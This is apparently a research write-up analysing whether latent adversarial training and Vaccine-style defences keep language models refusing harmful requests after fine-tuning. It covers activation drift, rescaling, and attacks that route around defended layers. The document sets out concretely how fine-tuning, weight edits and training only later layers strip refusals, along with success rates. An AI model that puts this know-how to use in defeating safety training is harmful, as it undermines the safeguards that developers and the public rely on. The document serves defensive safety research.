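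Robustness to activation changes of size up to ε doesn't guarantee robustness to such an edit, because removing the direction r moves h by the size of its component along r, which can exceed ε. In the toy model, ε is 4, but removing the direction (1, 0) from h = (10, 0) moves h by 10. The weight edit also changes matrices after the last defended layer.

The effect of the edit also varies with the prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models on 159 harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of them when given its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe, and with 79.9% when not. For the edited Qwen 7B, whose default system prompt has no safety instructions, the rates were 79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without it. A guarantee for harmful requests under one system prompt may therefore not hold for the same requests under another.

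### Several defended layers

With one defended layer, every later weight is downstream. Defending more layers brings many of these weights within the scope of the proof.

Let f₁ be the part of the model up to the first defended layer, f₂ the blocks from there to the second, and so on, with g the part after the last. Suppose the model behaves well under all joint shifts, meaning any combination of one shift at each defended layer with each shift inside its own bound. Someone then changes the weights in any of the f's but not in g. Write h′ₖ for the new model's activation at defended layer k, and let

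δₖ = f′ₖ(h′ₖ₋₁) − fₖ(h′ₖ₋₁)

δₖ is the change in the output of one stretch of blocks when the new weights replace the old ones and the input stays the same. For the first stretch, that input is x. Adding δ₁ to the original model's activations at the first defended layer gives h′₁. Applying the original f₂ to h′₁ and adding δ₂ gives h′₂. Repeating this through the last defended layer gives the unchanged g exactly the input it receives in the updated model. If every δₖ is within its bound, the updated model behaves well on x.

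The total drift at a late layer can be larger than any of these shifts. Suppose f₂ doubles its input and the new weights subtract 1 in each of the two stretches. The drift at the second layer is then −3, because f₂ doubles the first −1 to −2 and the second stretch subtracts another 1. A bound of 1 at each layer still covers the update, so comparing the total drift with the second layer's bound would overstate the shift needed there.

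The guarantee has to cover shifts at several layers at once. A model might withstand a shift at layer 8 or a shift at layer 16 but fail when both occur together, and fine-tuning usually changes the blocks leading up to each layer. Sheshadri and colleagues optimised the shifts at their four layers together, so their training aims at this kind of guarantee, though only at prompt positions.

How much of the model this covers depends on the last defended layer. In the refusal experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, that was layer 30 of 32, which leaves out two blocks and the final matrix that scores the tokens. In their backdoor removal experiments, it was layer 28. The version of LAT in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* shifts the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, which leaves out all the blocks after layer 24. Some weights will always come after the last defended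 layer, because developers can't simply defend the final activation too. As Jermyn noted, an adversary there can push the output toward any word.

The 2021 paper *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* treats the final layer separately for a similar reason. It limits how much each weight in a plain layered network may change, then bounds how far the gap between two output scores can move. Each changed layer before the last adds an error term to the bound. The final layer has its own term, which grows with the size of its input activations. In the toy model, likewise, lowering the first entry of v by 0.6 lowers the score by 6, because the first entry of h is 10.

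### Changes after the last defended layer

Even if ε is unlimited, activation robustness doesn't restrict what a change to the downstream weights can do. To withstand shifts of any length, the downstream part of a model must refuse whatever activation it receives, since a long enough shift can turn h into any vector. The toy model does this if v = (0, 0) and it refuses when v·h is greater than −1, although nobody would want such a model because it refuses harmless prompts too. Raising the threshold from −1 to 1 then ends refusal on every prompt.

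Some downstream changes do act like shifts. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, use an identity for a matrix w that reads the activation h:

(w + wA)h = w(h + Ah)

Changing the matrix by wA has the same effect as shifting the activation by Ah. In the toy model, changing v from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0) is equivalent to a shift of (−2, 0). That shift is within ε, so activation robustness covers the weight change. Changing v to (0.4, 0) is equivalent to a shift of (−6, 0), which is longer than ε.

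This helps less in a transformer, where many matrices read the residual stream. A shift affects all of them and also continues along the stream toward the output. A change to one matrix affects only what that matrix computes, so there may be no shift that reproduces it. The section on how later layers read activations covers the evidence from real models.

### Why ε has no absolute meaning

If we double W in the toy model, so that it multiplies its input by 10, and halve v to (0.5, 0), the harmful prompt gives h = (20, 0) and its refusal score is still 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5. Every other input also keeps its score, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. But the distance from h to the point where refusal ends doubles to 5/0.5 = 10, which means the model withstands activation shifts twice as large.

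*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same trick on networks with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The paper argues against measures of how sensitive the loss is to weight changes, because this rescaling can make those measures almost arbitrarily large.

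Rescaling is even easier in most current transformers, because each block first normalises the vector it reads from the residual stream, dividing it by a measure of its size. Doubling the token vectors, along with every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, doubles the stream everywhere. The normalisation cancels the doubling, so the output stays practically the same, but a shift of length 6 now has the effect that a shift of length 3 had before.

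A model could therefore appear to gain activation robustness in training merely by making its activations larger. When Miyato and colleagues trained a text classifier against bounded shifts to its word vectors, they normalised the vectors to prevent this. In LAT, the loss on ordinary conversations wouldn't prevent activations from growing, because that loss depends only on the model's outputs. Developers can check for this growth by comparing the lengths of activations before and after training.

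Rescaling can even make a model easier to fine-tune out of refusing. Take one step of gradient descent, with step size 0.02, to lower the refusal score in both versions of the toy model:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the end of refusal, before the step | 5 | 10 |
| First entry of v, before and after | 1 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| First entry of W, before and after | 5 → 4.96 | 10 → 9.98 |
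| Distance h moves | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Refusal score after the step | 2.9 | −3.0 |

Only the rescaled model stops refusing, even though it withstands larger activation shifts than the original and its h moves less. This happens because the gradient with respect to v is h, which has doubled, while v has halved. Dinh and colleagues show more generally that multiplying one layer's weights by a factor and dividing the next layer's weights by the same factor divides the first layer's gradient by that factor and multiplies the next layer's gradient by it. The gap between the models is smaller with an optimiser that moves every weight by a similar amount. If v and W each change by the same amount, the original stops refusing after a change of about 0.45 and the rescaled model after about 0.24.

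Stating ε as a fraction of the typical length of an activation removes the effect of overall scale, but not the effect of every weight change that leaves the network's function the same. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is only one such change. For instance, one could double just the first entry of h and halve just the first entry of v. If most prompts gave small first entries, the typical length would hardly change, but the distance to the point where refusal ends would still double. The whitening that Sheshadri and colleagues tried avoids this in principle, because doubling an entry also doubles its normal variation.

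Comparing drift with ε makes sense within a single model if both are measured at the same layer and in the same norm. A rescaling that doubles the activations before and after fine-tuning also doubles the drift and the size of the shifts the model can withstand, so their ratio stays the same.

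## How fine-tuning moves activations beyond the trained bound

Latent adversarial training keeps every perturbation within ε, but ordinary fine-tuning puts no limit on drift.

### Why drift has no built-in limit

Many small fine-tuning steps can together move an activation beyond the trained bound ε. Suppose ε is 6 and each step moves the activation on a harmful prompt by 0.05. If all the steps point in the same direction, the drift exceeds ε after about 120 steps. If their directions were random, most of the movement would cancel out and it would typically take about 14,400. Examples that all reward compliance probably push in similar directions, so an attacker should need far fewer than 14,400 steps.

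Changes in different blocks also compound. If each of 32 blocks adds 0.1 of new drift to the residual stream and enlarges the drift it receives by 5%, the total after the last block is about 7.5, rather than 3.2 without the enlargement. Real blocks may also shrink or cancel drift. Defending several layers helps because the proof then depends only on the drift added within each stretch of blocks, but drift can still compound within a stretch.

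Neither an attacker nor an ordinary customer has any reason to measure activations during fine-tuning. The attacker trains until the model complies, giving up only if the model's answers become useless first, and the customer trains until the model does well on their task.

Activation robustness can even make a large drift more likely. Suppose a model refuses under every activation shift of size at most ε, and an attacker can change only the weights upstream of those activations. The model still refuses while the drift is within ε, so the attacker keeps training until the refusals stop, at which point the drift must exceed ε.

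### Vaccine

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) tried to make models robust to fine-tuning by training them to withstand bounded activation shifts. They designed the method for fine-tuning services, where the vendor safety-trains a model before it knows what data customers will upload.

Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly from a film-review task but with some harmful answers mixed in. They compared the attention layers' outputs on the safety data before and after fine-tuning, and called the L2 norm of the difference "harmful embedding drift". For a linear layer, the difference is the ΔWx from the previous section. Both the drift and the model's share of unsafe answers grew with the share of harmful examples. They conjectured that the drift broke the safety training.

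Their defence, also called Vaccine, makes two passes through the model for every batch of safety data. The first pass finds qₗ, the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the output of attention layer l, and sets a shift for each layer:

δₗ = ρqₗ / √(‖q₁‖² + … + ‖q_L‖²)

Here L is the number of layers, and ρ is the perturbation bound. The second pass adds all the shifts, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates them. Using two passes roughly doubles the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama-2-7B.

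Unlike the LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues, Vaccine is untargeted and finds the shifts with a single gradient step. It also applies one bound, ρ, to the combined shift across all layers. If the gradients at 32 layers have equal length, each layer's shift is only about 0.18ρ.

Huang and colleagues plotted drift and safety loss during customer fine-tuning. In the model with ordinary safety training, drift began to rise around step 1,000 and safety loss around step 1,500. Both stayed lower in the Vaccine model. The timing fits the idea that drift causes the damage, but the same weight updates produce both changes, so drift could instead be a side effect. Vaccine trains a model to tolerate drift, but the Vaccine model also drifted less, so the plot can't show how well it would have tolerated the ordinary model's level of drift.

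The table shows the share of answers that an automated classifier marked as unsafe after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine helped at every level of harmful data, but its advantage fell from 9.8 percentage points at 5% to 3.4 at 20%. Even before customer fine-tuning, the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of the test prompts. With the harmful share fixed at 5%, increasing the fine-tuning data from 500 to 2,500 examples raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 41.4% to 55.4%.

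Making the trained bound ρ 1,000 times larger, from 0.01 to 10, lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 54.4% to 44.2%, and accuracy on the film reviews fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. This suggests that the size of the bound is not the main reason the model becomes unsafe after fine-tuning. Random shifts gave a worse trade-off between safety and accuracy. One setting left 56.0% of answers unsafe with 73.8% accuracy, whereas gradient-based shifts with ρ = 2 left 49.0% unsafe with 93.6% accuracy.

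Vaccine had a similarly small benefit in a later test on a newer model. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. On the film-review task, 61.4% of the model's answers were unsafe with Vaccine, compared with 67.8% with no defense. Averaged over four tasks, the rates were 62.5% with Vaccine and 70.7% without it.

### Choosing which layers to perturb

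Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that perturbing only some layers could work better than perturbing all of them. When they perturbed only about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, 14.6% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning, compared with 23.75% when they perturbed all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful examples, which suggested that layers could be chosen by gradient size instead of by trying every combination.

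At intervals during training, T-Vaccine measures the length of each layer's gradient on a batch of harmful prompts and answers. At each step it picks a few layers at random, usually eight, with longer-gradient layers more likely to be picked. It perturbs and trains only those layers and freezes the rest for that step.

When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, T-Vaccine produced unsafe outputs 14.97% of the time, compared with 23.75% for Vaccine. When 40% was harmful, the rates were 48.3% for T-Vaccine, 59.9% for Vaccine, and 79.2% for a model with ordinary safety training. T-Vaccine also cut peak memory use from 34 to 23 gigabytes. It had little room to improve safety on Qwen2-7B, where ordinary safety training already kept the unsafe rate to 2.6%.

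T-Vaccine's better results may have more than one cause. It divides the same total ρ among fewer layers, so if the gradients are equal, each of eight layers gets a shift twice as long as each of 32 layers would. It also changes which weights the safety training updates.

### Does fine-tuning stay in the trained neighbourhood?

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combine Vaccine with Booster to make VaccineBooster. Booster is a defence that simulates harmful weight updates during safety training. They argue that Vaccine's training makes the model safe in a neighbourhood around its activations, which is "exactly the neighborhood that a later harmful fine-tuning step would explore".

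Checking this would require recording the attention outputs on harmful prompts throughout an attack, calculating how much each layer's new weights shift them, and comparing the shifts with ρ. Akram and colleagues measured the model's answers instead. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples, and asked it ten harmful questions before and after this attack. They counted refusals and harmful keywords in the answers, and used OpenAI's moderation service to score how harmful the answers after the attack were.

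Before the attack, all versions of the model refused all ten questions. Afterwards, the version with Vaccine alone refused three and VaccineBooster refused two. In a second run with the same settings, VaccineBooster refused four. The version with Booster alone refused five.

These results bear on the premise even without activation measurements. The attack trained only the attention layers' query, key and value matrices, which affect the rest of the model only through the attention outputs. Vaccine had perturbed exactly those outputs, so the attack is equivalent to a set of shifts at defended layers, and the proof for several layers applies to it. Since most refusals disappeared, either the attack's shifts were longer than ρ, which contradicts the premise, or the training had left harmful shifts within ρ on these questions, which means the neighbourhood wasn't safe. The experiment can't show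 which of these happened.

Akram and colleagues also varied ρ, keeping the Booster settings fixed:

| ρ | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) | Answers flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.340 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.352 | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.329 | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.221 | 30% |

A neighbourhood eight times as wide preserved no more refusals, although the answers became somewhat less harmful by the moderation score. With ten questions and one run per row, one answer changes a percentage by 10 points, so even the trend in harmfulness is uncertain. Akram and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they had no undefended model for comparison.

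The newer version also uses ρ differently from the original Vaccine. It shifts every layer by length ρ, whereas in Huang and colleagues' original, the shifts across all layers have a combined length of ρ. With 32 layers and ρ = 2, the combined length is about 11.3 in the newer version and 2 in the original.

### Measurements of drift

No published study seems to have trained a model with LAT, fine-tuned it, and compared the activation drift at the defended layers with ε, though researchers have measured drift in other ways.

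Lu and colleagues tested whether limiting activation drift keeps a model safe. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples while penalizing the distance between its activations and the original model's at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance stayed near 35, while the share of unsafe answers rose from 12% to 59%. Training on harmless film reviews, without the penalty, moved the activations further. Average drift is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model has become unsafe.

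This doesn't contradict the size condition, because that model wasn't trained to withstand shifts of 35. A shift of 35 is several times larger than the ε of 2 or 6 in the LAT implementations described earlier, even though the penalty limited the drift. But 35 is an average over all layers of one model, and later layers usually have activations with larger norms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

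Other measurements are even harder to compare with ε. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compares drift on harmful prompts after fine-tuning under several defences, but rescales all the lengths to a common range, which removes the units. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports plain Euclidean distances at each layer for 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts, but the training it measures adds refusals rather than removing them. On jailbreak prompts, LoRA moved the activations further than full fine-tuning did.

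*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measures drift along only one direction in each layer, the difference between a chat model's activations and those of the base model it came from. It checks how far along this direction the activations lie after the chat model is fine-tuned on insecure code. The fine-tuned model had lost part of the component that distinguished the chat model from the base model. The change in this component is a lower bound on the total drift, which could be much larger.

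Drift can also carry a lot of information about the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. Adding a scaled-up version of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

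When Minder and colleagues reset the activations along the direction of the average difference to their original values, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. However, the average understates the drift on individual inputs, because changes that vary from one input to the next cancel out. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and mixing unrelated text into narrow training data greatly weakened the trace. A vendor who sees a small average difference therefore can't conclude that every prompt's activations have stayed close to their original values.

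### Fine-tuning as a constant steering vector

One objection is that fine-tuning often has nearly the same effect as adding one small vector to the activations on every input. If that vector is added at a defended layer and is shorter than ε, a model robust to activation perturbations is also robust to it.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for the first part of this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where a model must infer something its training data never states, such as which city a code name refers to. In one set of experiments, they put a LoRA adapter on a single layer and examined the vectors it added at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. On most tasks, a steering vector trained from scratch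 did at least as well as LoRA.

Steering vectors can also account for larger changes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors in the residual stream, and recovered much of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning.

But a constant vector can still be large. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes attempts to steer a model with directions taken from a LoRA adapter. The results were inconclusive, and visible effects required vectors more than 50 times the normal size of the activations. That adapter was for reasoning, and vectors that remove refusals may well be smaller, but the example shows that a simple update can correspond to a very large shift.

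A short vector that is enough to change an ordinary model may not be enough after LAT. If a short vector already lowers the loss, gradient descent doesn't have to lengthen it. If LAT makes the short vector ineffective, the loss stays high, and training can lengthen the vector, turn it in another direction, or change weights elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues retrained steering vectors for the same task from different random starts, the vectors pointed in quite different directions, so blocking one would leave the others available. LAT is meant to block every direction up to length ε, which is much better than blocking one, but it doesn't cover longer vectors.

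Lu and colleagues offer further evidence that fine-tuning can make a model unsafe through many different weight changes. They restricted a LoRA update to the form ΔW = BAᵀ, where A is a fixed random vector and B is a trainable vector. In all eight trials, each with a new A, harmful training raised the share of unsafe answers above 65%. The eight weight changes were nearly perpendicular to each other.

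This shows that many different weight changes can remove refusals, but they may all cause similar activation shifts. The activation shift at such a layer is B(A·x), which always lies along B. Random choices of A make the weight changes nearly perpendicular even if training finds the same B every time. A defence that blocks a few directions in weight space would miss most of these weight changes, while one that blocks directions in activation space might do better.

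### How harmless updates can curve toward harm

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) explains how a benign fine-tuning update can start out missing the directions in weight space that safety depends on and still end up moving along them. This is puzzling because safety seems to depend on a small number of directions among billions of weights, and an update for an unrelated task should miss nearly all of them.

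They define alignment loss as the fall in the average log-probability of good answers to safety-related prompts. They assume that the original model already gives these answers with ideal probabilities, so its alignment loss is at a minimum. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss is then approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to weight changes in each direction. For a random change of length η in a model with n weights, the expected loss is η² times the sum of F's diagonal entries, divided by 2n. If the number of sensitive directions is fixed and n is very large, the expected loss is close to zero. But fine-tuning isn't random, and its direction changes as training proceeds.

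The theory applies when three conditions hold:

- alignment is sensitive to a small set of directions in weight space and barely responds to the rest;
- the fine-tuning gradient is at first nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions;
- the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later updates toward the sensitive directions.

Let g be the fine-tuning gradient at the start, let ∇g be the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and let t be training time (the step size multiplied by the number of steps). For small t, the weights have moved by

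Δθ ≈ −tg + ½t²(∇g)g

The term −tg is harmless to alignment because g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions. The other term may not be, since moving along −g changes the gradient. If γ is the size of the sensitive part of (∇g)g, weighted by how much alignment responds to it, then the weighted movement in those directions is about ½γt². Alignment loss is half the square of this movement, or about γ²t⁴/8.

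A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Suppose both start at 0, the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, and the alignment loss is 500b². At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first raises only a. But once a is positive, raising b also lowers the fine-tuning loss. After a time t, a is about t and b is about ½t². At t = 0.1, b is 0.005 and the alignment loss is 0.0125. At t = 0.2, b is 0.02 and the alignment loss is 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the alignment loss by 16.

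A fourth-power curve is almost flat at first and then rises steeply, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure. A vendor therefore can't reliably extrapolate from the first few steps. If activations on harmful prompts respond mainly to the sensitive directions, their drift would grow roughly with t², and a run that has drifted by a tenth of ε after 100 steps could reach ε after little more than 300.

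The law is a lower bound for early training only, and it describes smooth gradient descent, not the noisier optimisers that people normally use. It also does not directly cover LAT, which might change both the sensitive directions and γ. The degradation that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only where the conditions hold, and they found that measuring the curvature condition in real models would take too much computation.

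Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated it. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much each final weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, overlap mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, but it missed a set of 100 ordinary instructions they had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Fine-tuning on that set raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5.

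With LoRA, overlap did not clearly predict harm, and not every run did damage. After training on dialogue summaries or school math problems, the Llama model scored 1.10, practically the same as before. None of these tests tracked alignment loss over time, so the fourth-power curve remains a prediction.

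## How fine-tuning changes the way later layers read the activations

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing without changing the activations at a defended layer, by changing only the weights after that layer. Robustness to activation perturbations is defined with those weights held fixed.

### Routing around a defended layer

In a standard transformer, later blocks receive only the residual stream, so fine-tuning cannot bypass a defence applied to that stream. But it can change how later weights turn the same activations into an answer. It can also move the activations beyond the bound used in training, or shift them at token positions where training added no shifts. If the defence covers only the attention or MLP outputs, fine-tuning can also change the stream through the other part of the block.

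Some versions of LAT perturb activations at only some token positions. The version that *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses for comparison perturbs only the activations of the last 20 tokens, at a single layer. In a text of 60 tokens, fine-tuning can change the activations of the other 40, and attention in later blocks can carry that change to the position where the answer begins.

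Fine-tuning can change a part of a block that the developer does not monitor. Suppose the stream enters a block with a refusal score of 3, attention adds 4 and the MLP adds nothing, for a total of 7. If fine-tuning makes the MLP add −5, the total falls to 2, but the attention output stays at 4. A developer who monitors only that attention output will see no drift. Vaccine trains the model against shifts to attention outputs, which covers more than this monitoring does because the shifts also enter the stream. If the bound is large enough, a shift to the next block's attention output can reproduce the MLP's change. Changes to the last block's MLP output remain uncovered because no attention output comes after it.

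### Fine-tuning only the later layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested directly whether the fine-tuned weights in later layers are enough to remove refusal. They fine-tuned six open chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same text and, at every token of the answer, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's.

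In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the original activations at layer 15 of 32 brought back at least half of the refusals. The attack had also changed the weights after layer 15, but those weights still turned the original activations into refusals. This attack therefore seems to have worked mainly through drift in the first half of the model.

Next, they froze the layers up to roughly the depth where refusal had come back and repeated the attack on the later layers. On the same text, the activations at the top frozen layer were identical to the original model's, so the drift there was zero. The table shows the range over three training runs. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged which answers were unsafe.

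| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 70–86% |

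All six models stopped refusing. In Llama, the depth at which the original activations restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. When the attack could no longer work through early drift, gradient descent removed refusal by changing the later layers.

Freezing helped against small amounts of harmful data. On Llama, it preserved refusal after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples but not on 25. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8–14%. Freezing could protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker can use more of them.

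Lee and colleagues also trained only the last one or two layers. Refusal rates still fell to between 0% and 13% on four of the models, while the two OLMo models kept rates of 33–96%. This matters for LAT because the last layer it defends is usually a few blocks before the end, at about 90% of the model's depth in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

But a model that no longer refuses doesn't necessarily give harmful help. With the last four layers trainable, Llama gave unsafe answers to 70–75% of requests, while Qwen2.5-14B gave them to at most 2%, even though it explicitly refused only 1–3%. Changing the last few layers may sometimes remove only stock refusal phrases.

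### The safety-routing study

Guo and colleagues proposed that benign fine-tuning also does its damage in a model's last layers. In their account, the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but those layers no longer map that representation to a refusal. They tested their Llama and Qwen models as released and after training on 256 or 10,000 safety examples. They also gave Llama safety training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Fine-tuning that version on 100 ordinary examples raised its rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 67%.

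Part of their evidence is a measure of how sensitive refusal is to weight changes. They estimated the Fisher information matrix, which Springer and colleagues also used, separately for each weight matrix b from 100 harmful requests:

F_b = (1/100) × the sum over i of gᵢgᵢᵀ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing request i with respect to the entries of b. The sharpness of b is the largest eigenvalue of F_b, which equals the largest value of vᵀF_b v over unit vectors v. When the sharpness is high, a small weight change in some direction can strongly affect the probability of refusing.

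Safety training lowered sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last MLP. By comparison, in a model trained to answer science questions, sharpness for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

The rise in sharpness may be as much a result of losing refusal as a cause of it. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p. This is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.5 when p is 0.5, and the squares of these values differ by a factor of 2,500. Sharpness should therefore fall when training makes refusals nearly certain and rise when they become unlikely, whichever layers are responsible. Accuracy on the science questions fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%, so a smaller rise there isn't surprising. This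 doesn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so the measure may still help identify which layers are responsible.

Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to activations at intermediate layers to see which tokens score highest. At the position where the answer begins, scores for refusal words still rose through the late layers of the fine-tuned model, but scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher.

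To test causation, they copied the safety-trained model's activation into the fine-tuned model at one layer, only at the first answer position. Copying at later layers restored more of the lost margin between refusal and compliance scores, and copying at the last layer restored 96.9% of it. They concluded that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the last block, so copying its activation copies nearly everything that determines the next token, and the result would be close to 100% wherever the damage began. Copying activations at earlier layers may seem to have little effect because attention in later blocks still reads the fine-tuned model's activations at every other position. When Lee and colleagues replaced a layer's full activations, refusal returned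 from about the middle layer onward, though they tested harmful rather than benign fine-tuning.

Even after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, training on 50 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry", with no further training, cut unsafe answers after a 100-example run from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. These results show that small interventions can restore refusal. They are weaker evidence that the model can still distinguish harmful requests, since a language model tends to continue a refusal that has already begun.

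### Whether the model still recognises harm

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models with up to about 32 billion parameters. They then applied these probes, without retraining, to 138 versions of the models fine-tuned on benign data.

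At the last token of the request, the probes kept 97–113% of their original separation in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had moved the activations there, but mostly in ways that didn't affect the probes. The model computes the first word of its reply at a later token, the last one in the chat template, which is the fixed text between the request and the answer. At that token, the probes kept a median of only 38% of their separation in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the other models. The activations for harmful requests that a model complied with had also moved furthest toward the harmless side.

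The two groups of models began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, well before the final layer that Guo and colleagues emphasise. If the defended layer is at 20% of the depth, most of this difference is a change in how later blocks process the request. If it is at 90%, the same change appears as activation drift at the template's last token. A single fine-tuning run can therefore violate the condition that downstream weights stay fixed for one defended layer and the limit on perturbation size for another.

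Probes can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the probes kept a median of 84% of their separation at the request's last token in models with weakened refusals. The surviving information also need not come from safety training. Lee and colleagues found that models without any safety training separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions. The models without safety training scored 0.91–0.94 and the safety-trained versions 0.95–0.98, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

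### Wrappers and bypasses

Earlier work had already suggested that fine-tuning leaves abilities in place and changes how the model uses them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks, where they knew exactly which abilities a model had. One model learned to count the letter a in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always had one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one, without learning to count b.

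Fine-tuning can add a small change g, called a wrapper, on top of an old ability C, so that the model computes g(C(x)). The wrapper usually sits in the later half of the network. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the model's ability to count occurrences of a.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write children's stories, which they trained to stop writing plot twists and then to write them again. After the first stage, two of the models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, and 30 steps of retraining raised this to 44% and 56%. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12%, but it reached only 31% after 30 steps and needed between 300 and 3,000 steps to reach 81%. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the old abilities more deeply, so fine-tuning often adds only a thin wrapper around them, but not always.

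Preference training can leave unwanted components intact too. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less toxic. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

MLP(h) = the sum over i of σ(kᵢ·h)vᵢ

Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ, which reads the activation h, and a value vector vᵢ, which the neuron adds to the residual stream. The function σ keeps positive inputs and sends most negative ones close to zero. DPO barely changed the value vectors that promoted toxic words, but it shifted the activations so that the corresponding keys responded less.

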